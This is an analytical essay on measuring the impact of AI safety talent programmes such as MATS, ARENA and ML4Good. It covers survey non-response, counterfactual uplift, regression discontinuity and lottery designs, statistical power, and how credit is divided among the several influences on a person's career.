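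About 36% of all alumni (78% of the 46% who replied) are known from the survey to be doing alignment work. The true share is between 36%, if none of the 54% who did not reply do such work, and 90%, if all of them do. In general, with a response rate r and a share p among respondents, the share in the whole group lies between rp and rp + (1 − r).

Neither extreme is likely. If the people who did not reply were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the share among all alumni would be 57%. But we can't tell from the survey alone whether 57% is a better guess than 78%.

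MATS's correction to its survey results is a slight hint that late responders may differ from earlier ones. The original results included one respondent (1.4%) working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS later listed three alumni of these programmes who had put themselves in that category, two of whom first completed the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Two people are little evidence, and one of the three described the job as both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. Still, people who have left alignment research have less reason to answer a survey from an alignment programme.

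Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, found in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that only two of 17 talent programmes had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The paper gives the example of LASR Labs, a London research programme, which says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. If such a figure came from a survey that a third of alumni had answered, it would establish only that at least 30% of all alumni had done so. Talos, a European fellowship in AI policy, gives the counts behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni).

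Looking up alumni's career records doesn't depend on their answering a survey, but it can miss a different group of people. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes Clay's dataset of 647 fellowship profiles, which suggests that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The dataset includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, though, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, they would establish only that at least 40% of alumni work in AI safety, which is not much higher than the minimum from the MATS survey.

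Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and he regards it as a rough indication. The definition could matter, because he estimated that around 30 of the fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies but were not explicitly on their safety teams. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship, who provide no evidence yet about what alumni do. Clay lists the share who remain in the field after one, two and three years as an open question.

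The audit by Thomas-Walters prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment in 2026 that it had previously used only in a funding application. By ML4Good's account, the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an extrapolation to people who did not respond and a full cost per outcome. Staff chose the outcome measures before they sent the survey, so they could not pick whichever turned out best, but they did not choose them before the bootcamps took place. The assessment has no comparison group, though ML4Good intends to add one for its next cohort.

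Any estimate of ML4Good's cost per outcome is very sensitive to the uplift. ML4Good has put the average cost of a bootcamp at about €30,000 for some 20 participants, or €1,500 each. Each added researcher costs €30,000 if a bootcamp adds one for every 20 participants, and €150,000 if it adds one for every 100. An evaluator would need the records of several hundred participants to tell those two rates apart, even if they knew for certain which participants the bootcamp had converted. ML4Good has participants agree in advance to complete later surveys, which should help.

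### What the questions can reveal

Even if every former participant replied, the answers might not measure uplift. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but this is a placement rate, since the question was about their current work. MATS also reported that for 78% of respondents, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The two figures measure different things and match by coincidence.

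Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, so the second 78% presumably refers only to those who had published. If so, about 38 people gave one of these answers, which is 53% of respondents and 24% of all alumni.

It is also unclear what probability "possibly" implies. For example, it might mean a 20% chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" might mean an 80% chance. MATS would then account for about 16% of the publications if everyone in the combined group had chosen "possibly", and about 62% if everyone had chosen "probably". Reporting the two answers separately would remove most of this uncertainty without collecting new data.

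A more basic problem is that publications don't show whether MATS changed someone's career. The most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share work, and 45% of alumni had written one. Someone who had spent that summer with another mentor would have written something else, so the particular post exists because of MATS, but its author might have worked in AI safety either way. Someone else could have published the same paper without MATS and then left the field because they couldn't find a job.

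The questions about jobs have a similar weakness, because a strong candidate who would have got the job without MATS can truthfully say that it helped. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round, and only 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress. More than a third said the programme helped as a credential, and about half said it helped with research or technical skills.

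In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the report's most significant finding. She thinks people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect.

Alumni's stated willingness to take part in MATS unpaid suggests strong motivation, but it is weaker evidence of uplift than it seems. A person may be willing to do so because they have no other way to get a mentor, in which case the programme could matter a great deal to them. Alumni also answered after seeing what MATS did for them, and not everyone can afford a summer without pay. The question more directly measures how much of the stipend a programme needs to pay. MATS used alumni feedback this way when it cut its stipend from $40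 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24.

MATS asked the same cohort of 63 scholars what they might have done that winter instead. This is closer to a true counterfactual question, and people can probably answer it quite well because many had other plans, but it covers only one winter. A student who would have gone back to university for those months might still have entered the field two years later, and someone who would have done independent research might have run out of money and left. Scholars could also choose several answers, so the percentages do not show how many of them would have done safety work anyway.

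The 2024 survey included a useful question about whether MATS had harmed any of the outcomes that alumni reported. Many said no. One respondent thought they would have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their job, and another said MATS had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement. If a programme draws five people into the field and puts one off, it has added four. Most surveys have no way to record the person who was put off, who is also among the least likely to reply.

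The question that matches the formula is "How likely is it that you would be working in AI safety today if you had never attended?" Subtracting the average answer of those who do work in the field from 100% gives the share of them whom the programme added, in their own opinion. This would count small effects that a yes-or-no question misses. If ten people each had a 10% chance of staying out of the field without the camp, it added one researcher on average, but probably none of them would call it pivotal. Some of the eight people who told Holton that the camp had nudged them may be in this position. If two of those eight would otherwise have stayed out, the rate among survey respondents rises from 17% to 25%.

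Respondents would still be guessing, and there is no obvious reason to expect their errors to cancel out. Some may give a programme too much credit out of gratitude, while others may give it too little because they like to think they would have succeeded anyway.

### How MATS alumni explain their progress

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. According to a 2026 analysis of the results, the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and the findings should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Among the ways MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff.

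Skills are the most common single answer, although the written summary of that analysis states that connections and a stronger CV dominate and that people mention skills less often. The summary is right only if the CV, connections and references are added together, which gives 75 mentions. That total counts mentions rather than people, since the same person could presumably choose more than one answer. The distinction affects what a placement is worth, because better skills make someone a better researcher, whereas a CV line or a reference mainly helps an employer choose that person over another candidate.

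The employment figures in the analysis look unreliable. It lists all 18 respondents whose last stage was the extension of the summer 2025 programme as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation. Either these categories overlap or someone miscoded the responses.

The publication figures are more believable, and they show why evaluators should compare cohorts at the same length of time after the programme. Between 64% and 100% of respondents from earlier cohorts had published since MATS, compared with 33% to 40% of those from summer 2025. The summer 2025 group had only just finished, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the programme had become worse. When MATS followed up the 2024 extension after about five months, 75% of scholars had published results in some form, including forum posts and code.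 Ryan Kidd, who oversaw the 2024 report, said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis.

### Measuring how much sooner people start

Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp's most important effect was bringing in new researchers, and they gave no value to getting people started sooner. Kidd replied that counting new researchers misses much of what MATS does, because a large part of its impact comes from people who might have entered the field anyway but would have taken much longer to become competent. He thought that without MATS, a junior researcher would typically apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

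The 2024 MATS survey offers limited support for Kidd's view. Ten per cent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average, the second three and a half, and everyone else nothing, the average across all alumni is about 1.4 months. That is modest for a programme meant mainly to speed people up, but the question was again about publications. Starting a career a year earlier might not bring any particular paper forward, because the person might never have written that paper otherwise.

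The answer options also made it hard to separate speed-up from uplift. For other achievements, such as founding an organisation, alumni could tick several effects at once. The organiser of two conferences ticked that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. At most one of these can be true of a single event, so an evaluator who added up the ticks would count the same benefit two or three times.

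ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills for technical AI safety research, asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The 27 participants in its sixth programme, held in September and October 2025, estimated an average of 10.8 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. The topics with the largest estimates were methods of studying a model's inner workings, at 3.5 weeks, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, at 3.3 weeks.

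A saving of 6.8 weeks for each of 27 people comes to about three and a half years. This would count as a speed-up under the general formula only if each participant then started work 6.8 weeks sooner. Someone who has to wait for the next round of fellowships gains less, or nothing. But someone who would have given up after a month of studying alone gains much more than 6.8 weeks, and belongs under uplift instead. The estimates also apply to the 2025 curriculum, which ARENA had expanded significantly by its eighth programme, in May and June 2026.

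ARENA's before-and-after ratings are more useful to its teachers than to someone counting added researchers. Participants' confidence in testing language models rose from 4.2 to 7.0 out of 10, and their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4. Some said they had rated their skills too highly at the start because they did not yet know how much there was to learn, so the real gain in skill may be larger. The smaller change in career confidence may be more relevant to uplift. People who start at 7.7 have mostly made up their minds, and ARENA selects for such people by advertising mainly where people already know about AI safety and preferring applicants who are likely to pursue it. High enjoyment ratings, such as the 9.7 out of 10 that ARENA reported for early 2026, are not evidence of uplift.

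The job figures from the last day of the 2025 autumn programme show why dates matter. Four of the 27 participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time work in technical AI safety within four months, and 23 were applying or planning to apply. ARENA reported that most participants with offers in the previous programme already had them when they arrived, and had come in order to do those jobs better. Offers held before arrival are not evidence of uplift or speed-up, though the training may have improved the participants' work.

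The date each person started their first full-time job in the field would be better evidence of how quickly people entered it. Evaluators can often find these dates in public career records, without relying on anyone's memory or estimate. To work out how much the program sped up entry, they would also need the dates for similar people who did not attend.

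## Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones

A programme can compare the applicants it accepted with those it rejected, who also wanted to enter the field, applied at the same time and went through the same assessment. If most of the strongest rejected applicants are working in AI safety two years later, the accepted applicants would probably have entered the field without the programme too.

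In a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, Thomas-Walters found that none had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. She used AI to search for the programmes' claims, then checked each figure against the live page. No programme had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two put caveats beside their headline figure, and one published a full cost per outcome. Programmes that discussed the counterfactual relied on participants' own opinions.

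She also noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term, though it had published the counts behind its estimate for its 2022 course. Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never released the results. Funders may therefore know more than the audit suggests, although outsiders can't check this.

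She suspects that MATS may be reporting the results of good selection as its own effect, and the same could be true of any selective programme. A fellowship that picked the most promising tenth of its applicants and then did nothing for them would still have a high placement rate.

### How a cutoff score can isolate the effect

Accepted applicants were stronger than rejected ones to begin with, so comparing the two whole groups would not isolate the programme's effect. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below the cutoff score for admission. Assessors can't reliably distinguish applicants whose scores differ by about a point, so people on either side of the cutoff should have similar prospects. If the share who go on to work in AI safety jumps at the cutoff, the programme is the most likely cause.

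In its simplest form, the analysis fits this equation to applicants near the cutoff:

outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + effect × admitted + error

The outcome is 1 for someone who works in AI safety at the chosen date and 0 for anyone else, and "admitted" is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The constant a is the expected outcome for a rejected applicant at the cutoff. The term with b accounts for higher-scoring applicants being more likely to work in AI safety whether or not they get in. The effect is the remaining jump at the cutoff, which is the uplift for applicants with that score.

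Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of a fellowship's alumni and 30% of all its rejected applicants end up in the field, a gap of 45 points. If the rate rises steadily with applicants' scores, reaching 60% just below the cutoff and 67% just above it, the fellowship's effect on applicants near the cutoff is only 7 points.

The cheapest version of the study uses past cohorts. Programmes already have the scores, and an evaluator can look up applicants' careers on LinkedIn and in publication lists. Thomas-Walters would use full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome and publications as a secondary one. The evaluator must search equally thoroughly for both groups. A fellowship's website may list its alumni, while a near-miss applicant (someone rejected with a score just below the cutoff) may be much harder to trace. Counting everyone who can't be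 found as outside the field will therefore make the programme look better than it is.

Comparing the groups at a single date also mixes uplift with speed-up. At 18 months, someone who entered the field at month 12 instead of month 24 because of the programme counts as an added researcher, but someone who entered at month 6 instead of month 12 adds nothing to the measured effect. Comparing when people in each group got their first jobs, as Thomas-Walters also suggests, would capture this speed-up.

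Applicants gave their details so that a programme could decide whether to admit them, and studying their later careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment under "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds for using personal data in Europe. It should also remove names before the analysis and not report on individuals. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox. Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, for sharing information about programme participants and job applicants who consent.

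One reader of the audit worried that a programme could analyse its data privately and share it only if it liked the result. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing their outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. They could also hide admission decisions from whoever classifies the applicants' careers.

The design needs a score that influences admission, which is a problem at MATS because mentors have the final say over fellows. Each research stream also reviewed its own applicants until MATS introduced a centralised review with its summer 2026 cohort, so earlier cohorts have many small cutoffs instead of one. Outcomes at 18 months for the first centralised cohort will not exist until late 2027.

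When a score influences admission but doesn't determine it, evaluators can use a "fuzzy" version of the design. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission from 20% to 70% and the share working in the field by 5 percentage points, the estimated effect of admission is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 percentage points.

### An effect on borderline applicants

A discontinuity study estimates the uplift for people near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters considers this estimate the most useful for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. She acknowledges that it may be the wrong one for deciding whether a programme should exist, since the strongest participants may gain more or less than the borderline ones.

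An assessor who has rated hundreds of applicants to programmes such as ML4Good's bootcamps argued that the design would miss most of what matters. In the assessor's view, ML4Good runs a bootcamp mainly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The assessor could not recall anyone admitted in the bottom tenth who ended up in the top tenth. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter the field anyway, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff.

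Both could be right, because uplift and the value of someone's research are separate factors. Suppose a bootcamp raises a top participant's chance of entering the field by 5 points and a borderline participant's by 20. If the top participant's research is worth ten times as much, the bootcamp adds 0.5 units of value through that person and 0.2 through the other. A discontinuity study would measure the borderline participant's 20 points but miss the top participant's larger contribution. Strong applicants who won a place but couldn't attend might serve as a comparison group for the top participants, though some will have declined because they had a better offer.

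The assessor also disputed that cutoffs are arbitrary. Some programmes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, so if 15 of 100 applicants pass, they run a bootcamp for 15 even with room for 25. This weakens the design only slightly, and the assessor agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates probably differ very little. But a fixed standard makes it easier for assessors to raise a favourite's score just enough to pass, because they know the passing score in advance.

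Many rejected applicants join other programmes, or reapply and get in. The comparison then measures what the programme adds beyond the alternatives that near-miss applicants found. That may suit a funder considering one grant, but it understates what all the programmes achieve together. If 30% of near-miss applicants soon attend the same programme or one just as good, the measured gap shrinks to 70% of the effect of attending.

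### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and treat an effect as detected if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

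Distinguishing a placement rate of 65% from one of 50% takes 7.85 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167 people. A slightly more exact formula gives 170. The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| Placement rate with the programme | Rate without it | Uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 30 points | 43 |
| 65% | 45% | 20 points | 96 |
| 65% | 50% | 15 points | 170 |
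| 65% | 55% | 10 points | 376 |
| 65% | 60% | 5 points | 1,471 |

These figures assume that the two groups differ only by chance, as they would after a lottery. A discontinuity design needs more people, because everyone admitted also has a higher score and the analysis has to separate the effect of admission from that of the score. If outcomes rise in a straight line with the score and the cutoff falls in the middle, the required sample is 2.75 times as large for bell-shaped scores and four times as large for evenly spread ones. This raises the requirement from 170 people in each group to between about 470 and 680. If 30% of the near-miss applicants also attend a similar programme later, the measured effect shrinks and the required sample roughly doubles again.

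Few programmes come close to this. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, ARENA takes about 30, and MATS took 120 in summer 2026. Even if every accepted applicant were borderline, one cohort from each would provide only about 165.

Introductory courses may be easier to evaluate. Detecting a difference between placement rates of 1% and 6% takes about 210 people in each group, compared with 1,471 for the same 5-point uplift at a fellowship, because rates near zero vary less by chance. BlueDot has taught thousands of people, so it could plausibly find enough borderline applicants on its own.

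Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 30 accepted and 30 rejected applicants, a gap would have to be at least about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true uplift were 10 points, any significant estimate in the programme's favour would be at least two and a half times the true figure. The blog post *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) makes this criticism of a study that estimated a gain of 5 to 10 years of life. The study had too little data to detect a gain of one or even two years, although one year would already have been a large effect.

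A non-significant result also does not mean that a programme failed. One reader of the audit, who works at CEA, feared that people would interpret a small study that way, while another replied that weak evidence can still improve a decision. If a study compared 30 accepted applicants with 30 rejected ones and found a gap of 5 percentage points, the uplift could plausibly be anything from −20 to 30 points. That range is very wide, but it would still rule out crediting a fellowship that has a 65% placement rate with all of its placements.

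Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes pool their data to get enough applicants for a discontinuity analysis. Their scoring scales differ, but an evaluator can measure how far each applicant scored from their own programme's cutoff. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety. The pooled estimate would also average programmes that may work very differently, so a good bootcamp's results could hide a useless one's. If there are still too few applicants, Thomas-Walters suggests a plain comparison of accepted and near-miss applicants, which needs fewer people but doesn't remove whatever small advantage the accepted group started with.

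### What such comparisons found in science

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied Dutch grants of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder used a strict threshold, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. Among applicants closest to the threshold, 26% of winners and 10% of losers later won a mid-career grant. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of these winners and 19% of these losers were full professors.

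However, the grant did not measurably increase publications or citations. Winners still advanced further in their careers, perhaps because winning made them look like better candidates. A fellowship could help its alumni in the same way, and a study that recorded only their jobs would count this as uplift. This is a good reason to record publications too, although they are a crude measure of research.

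Bol and colleagues also found that 59% of the narrow winners applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the narrow losers. Dividing the success rates by these figures implies that about 44% of the winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. The difference in applications therefore accounts for between 30% and about half of the gap in later grants. The losers applied less often even though they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad.

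If rejection discourages people from working on AI safety, near-miss applicants will do less of that work than they would have if the programme had never existed. Comparing accepted applicants with them would then overstate the programme's effect. The comparison would also overstate it if accepted applicants took jobs that near-miss applicants would otherwise have got.

The effect on later funding was much smaller when other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, against 15% of those who did not. Among the applicants closest to the cutoff, the rates were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap arose because funders chose people who were already more likely to win later funding, as Thomas-Walters suspects happens in AI safety. Even with nearly 1,700 borderline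 applicants, the researchers could not be sure that the remaining two-point difference was real.

American postdoctoral fellowships seem to have had modest positive effects. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied all applications from 1980 to 2000 to a scheme run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. An award led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018) summarizes research by Misty Heggeness and colleagues, who compared winners of these fellowships with very similar unsuccessful applicants in a pool of 14,276. They found that winning raised the chance of later NIH funding by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of a grant that marks an independent research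 career by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grant winners did not increase their publications or citations any more than rejected applicants did. Combining these results with similar studies from four other countries gave a small positive effect, but the paper attributed it to the normal development of young scientists who were already publishing a lot.

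Scientific careers follow a more settled path than careers in AI safety, where one introduction to a mentor might matter more. Even so, these results suggest that planning a study around a 15-point uplift may be too optimistic.

The case closest in size to an AI safety fellowship is a US training programme in dissemination and implementation research, a young field that studies how proven medical practices come into everyday use. Participants attended two five-day summer institutes and had a mentor for two years. Jacob, Gacad and colleagues (2020) compared 55 fellows with 47 unsuccessful applicants in *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output*. They took all outcomes from public databases and removed names before classifying publications and grants.

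After applying, 65% of the fellows and 32% of the others published in the field. But the groups already differed, since 36% of the fellows and 15% of the others had published in it before they applied. After adjusting for earlier publications, time since applying and years since graduation, Jacob and colleagues estimated that the programme multiplied the odds of publishing by 2.9 (95% interval 1.2 to 7.5). If 32% of the fellows would have published anyway, that interval corresponds to an increase of about 4 to 46 percentage points. A small programme can carry out such a study, but this result is too imprecise for a funder to tell an excellent programme from a mediocre one.

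### A start-up accelerator and a conference

A second cutoff within a programme can help evaluators find out which part of the programme works. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives new companies about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. About a fifth of participants also win a place in its entrepreneurship school, where they have monthly meetings to set goals and get introductions to useful people. The programme had one cutoff for entry and a less formal one for the school.

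Among 3,258 applicants, the researchers found no evidence that money and office space helped companies raise funds, grow or survive. Adding the school roughly tripled the money that companies near its cutoff raised over almost five years, from an average of $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled their average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8.

The finding about the school is less secure because only 59 of the 276 companies that competed for a place attended. The school also advertised its participants, so some of the gain may have come from reputation. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board at the time. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee did show that outsiders can trace thousands of applicants by collecting results from the web by hand and adding surveys.

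AI safety fellowships also combine money with mentoring. MATS selects fellows a second time for its extension, but most who apply are accepted, so there are few rejected fellows to compare them with.

The closest attempt within effective altruism, the movement many AI safety funders and programmes came from, compared people who attended a conference with people who did not, without using an admissions cutoff. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees of the 2023 EAGxAustralia conference before it and six months later, and found no change in behaviour that they could attribute to it.

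Readers objected that people who made the effort to attend were already more involved than the others, and that some may have had little room to become more so. They also pointed out that about 41% of the attendees did not complete the second survey, and that with only 78 people in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Someone who helps run such events added that their value often comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, whereas many of the survey questions were about things like attending more events. The conference had an admissions process, so a larger study might instead have compared borderline applicants who were accepted with those who were rejected.

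### Whether programmes should draw lots

Some readers of the audit wanted MATS to choose at random among its best applicants for one round, which would make the accepted and rejected groups comparable without any assumptions about scores. Kidd opposed this. He expects AGI within a few years and thinks every cohort counts, so he doesn't want to admit even slightly weaker fellows, especially if they would take up the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers, and MATS cannot make them accept people they did not choose. The results MATS cares about most, such as new organisations, senior appointments and influential research, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

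Kidd doubted that the findings would change much. They might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants or public campaigns, but he thought most of these already had about as much money as they could use. He suggested quicker alternatives, such as asking experts to judge each fellow's research at the end of the programme, or building a database of everyone in the field and tracing how they got there. An expert panel could tell MATS which fellows did well, but would still have to guess how those fellows would have done elsewhere.

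Thomas-Walters replied that urgency favors a retrospective study, which assigns no fellows to mentors and makes no cohort worse. She is right that this avoids Kidd's main objections. It also removes most of the wait, because the careers of people who applied two or three years ago are already visible. The study would also cost little. One reader suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. Answers from 340 people would then cost $17,000, less than the $27,000 in stipend and computing that MATS provided for a single fellow in summer 2026. Finding enough borderline applicants would be harder, especially in cohorts that had no common score.

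A lottery limited to near-equal applicants would be less disruptive than the one Kidd rejected. MATS could admit its 80 strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 80 for the last 40 places. Mentors would still get the fellows they most wanted, but they would have to accept the draw for the rest. Each cohort would supply 40 winners and 40 losers, so MATS would reach 170 in each group after five cohorts. At three cohorts a year, with 18 months of follow-up, results would be available nearly three years after the first draw. They could be available sooner if several programmes held lotteries at the same time.

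Some readers thought it unfair to leave a flagship fellowship to chance at a critical point in someone's career. Others answered that chance already decides many borderline cases, because assessors' rankings are so noisy, and that a programme could announce the rules in advance. One suggested giving losers a certificate saying they had qualified but lost the draw. This would also change what the study measures, because if employers valued the certificate as much as the fellowship's name, any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from the mentoring, training and contacts rather than the line on their CV.

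## Dividing credit among several influences on one career

Gabriel Wu works on alignment at OpenAI. When he started at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. He joined a small weekly discussion group on the subject, went to a long workshop in California, attended one of Redwood Research's bootcamps, and later led Harvard's student group for AI safety. The funders of the book, the workshop and the bootcamp could each reasonably report him as a success.

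Ryan Kidd took a similar route to running MATS. He read the same book, took an introductory course, joined the MATS pilot and attended a workshop in Berkeley. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes both men's accounts. Kidd ranked seven influences by importance, with his university's effective altruism group first and the research phase of MATS last. He ranked sixth an unsuccessful application to a research organisation, which had introduced him to its researchers' ideas, though few organisations would think to claim credit for influencing an applicant they rejected.

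Wu said members of the Harvard group kept prompting him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend the bootcamp. Part of the bootcamp's effect on him is therefore also an effect of the group.

### A survey of 217 careers

Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel led a survey for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to find out which influences had mattered most. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers its staff and advisers considered especially promising for longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. Many worked on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of the effective altruism movement. About 90% replied (217 people). Each respondent could claim $200 for themselves or a charity, and Rose guessed that the questions typically took about three hours.

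Respondents first brainstormed everything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world, compared with people of similar ability and background. They then picked the four most important factors. Later they rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms, and chose the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy used the answers to calculate four metrics:

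- Top factors: an item's share of all the entries in people's lists of four. There were 867 entries.
- Mentions: the share of respondents who brought up an item anywhere in the brainstorming section, however much or little it had mattered.
- Impact points: an item's share of all the points that respondents' ratings produced. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with the same numbers subtracted for hindrance. Respondents could use each of the two extreme ratings only three times.
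- Top influences: an item's share of all the entries in people's lists of three.

If someone gave an item two ratings, staff averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" came to (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point. If one entry named two influences, staff usually gave each half the credit. For example, they split the credit for a coaching session at 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, between the organisation and the coach.

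Open Philanthropy also produced a weighted version of each metric. Its advisers weighted every respondent by the expected value of their career, so someone with a weight of 200 counted twice as much as someone with 100. The advisers were very unsure of these weights, which affected some results a lot. OpenAI did much better on the weighted metrics, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

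### Where respondents placed the credit

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose gives about 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to particular people, 15% to written works, and 10% to local groups and other discussion platforms. This split uses only the top-factors metric, because the other metrics don't allow a fair comparison with individual people. When Rose left individuals out and used several metrics, organisations got 60–70%, written works 20–30%, and groups and platforms 10–20%.

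The 40% is a share of the entries in the four categories, not of everything that shaped these careers. Together, the four categories received only about 38% of the 867 entries. The rest went to influences such as the effective altruism community in general, a supportive family or the respondent's own altruism. Of all entries, organisations got about 15%, particular people 12%, written works 6%, and groups and platforms 4%.

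Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times as much impact as the others. The results looked much more even, with the highest-scoring of the 34 items receiving about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest, and none receiving more than 10% of the total.

Some of this flatness may come from the method. An item could get at most 10 points from one person's rating, so an influence that completely changed a career could score only ten times as much as one that helped slightly. The 34 items were also ones Open Philanthropy had expected to matter, which probably excluded many weak ones. Nobody adjusted the scores for cost, so two programmes with equal points could differ a hundredfold in points per dollar, the measure a funder needs.

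Local groups counted as one item among the 34, but they varied a great deal. Respondents named 66 of them, and Open Philanthropy found that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the groups' impact points, or 53% after weighting. Quite a few respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, so those groups were partly their own achievement. Some said that running the group had drawn them further in.

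### How far to trust the answers

The wording of a question could greatly change an influence's ranking. On the weighted metrics, local groups came first or tied for first when respondents named influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when they chose from a list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when it was on the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when it was not. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth replaced an influence from their top four with one from outside it when they later gave their top three. Rose could not tell which questions gave more accurate answers and recommended weighting the four metrics about equally.

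Rose also recommended mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's own rank. Respondents knew who was asking, and some may have credited Open Philanthropy for programmes it had funded. If so, the same experience could have earned points twice in a single survey, once for the programme and once for its funder.

The survey mainly collected success stories and, as Rose acknowledged, captured very little about people who had started towards this work and then left, or whom an influence had put off entirely. Open Philanthropy noted that people may remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were, or may want to seem as if they had always been sympathetic. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, before MATS existed.

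The main difficulty in using shares of credit to value a grant is that they don't measure its counterfactual effect. Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry about counterfactuals while brainstorming. It later asked whether something else would have had a similar effect, but none of the four metrics uses those answers.

### What later surveys added

The same funder ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of them listed among their top four influences at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting. University groups appeared on 25% of lists, 80,000 Hours on 20%, and the EA Global and EAGx conferences on 12%. Only six people listed MATS. Most of the effects dated from 2020 to 2022, so this survey also misses the fellowships' recent growth. The funder had found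 some respondents through the programmes it was evaluating, and respondents again knew that the funder was running the survey.

The 60% is a share of people, which can be much larger than a share of credit. If everyone listed four influences and 60% of people included exactly one funded programme, those programmes would make up 15% of all entries. University groups, with 82 mentions, would make up about 6%.

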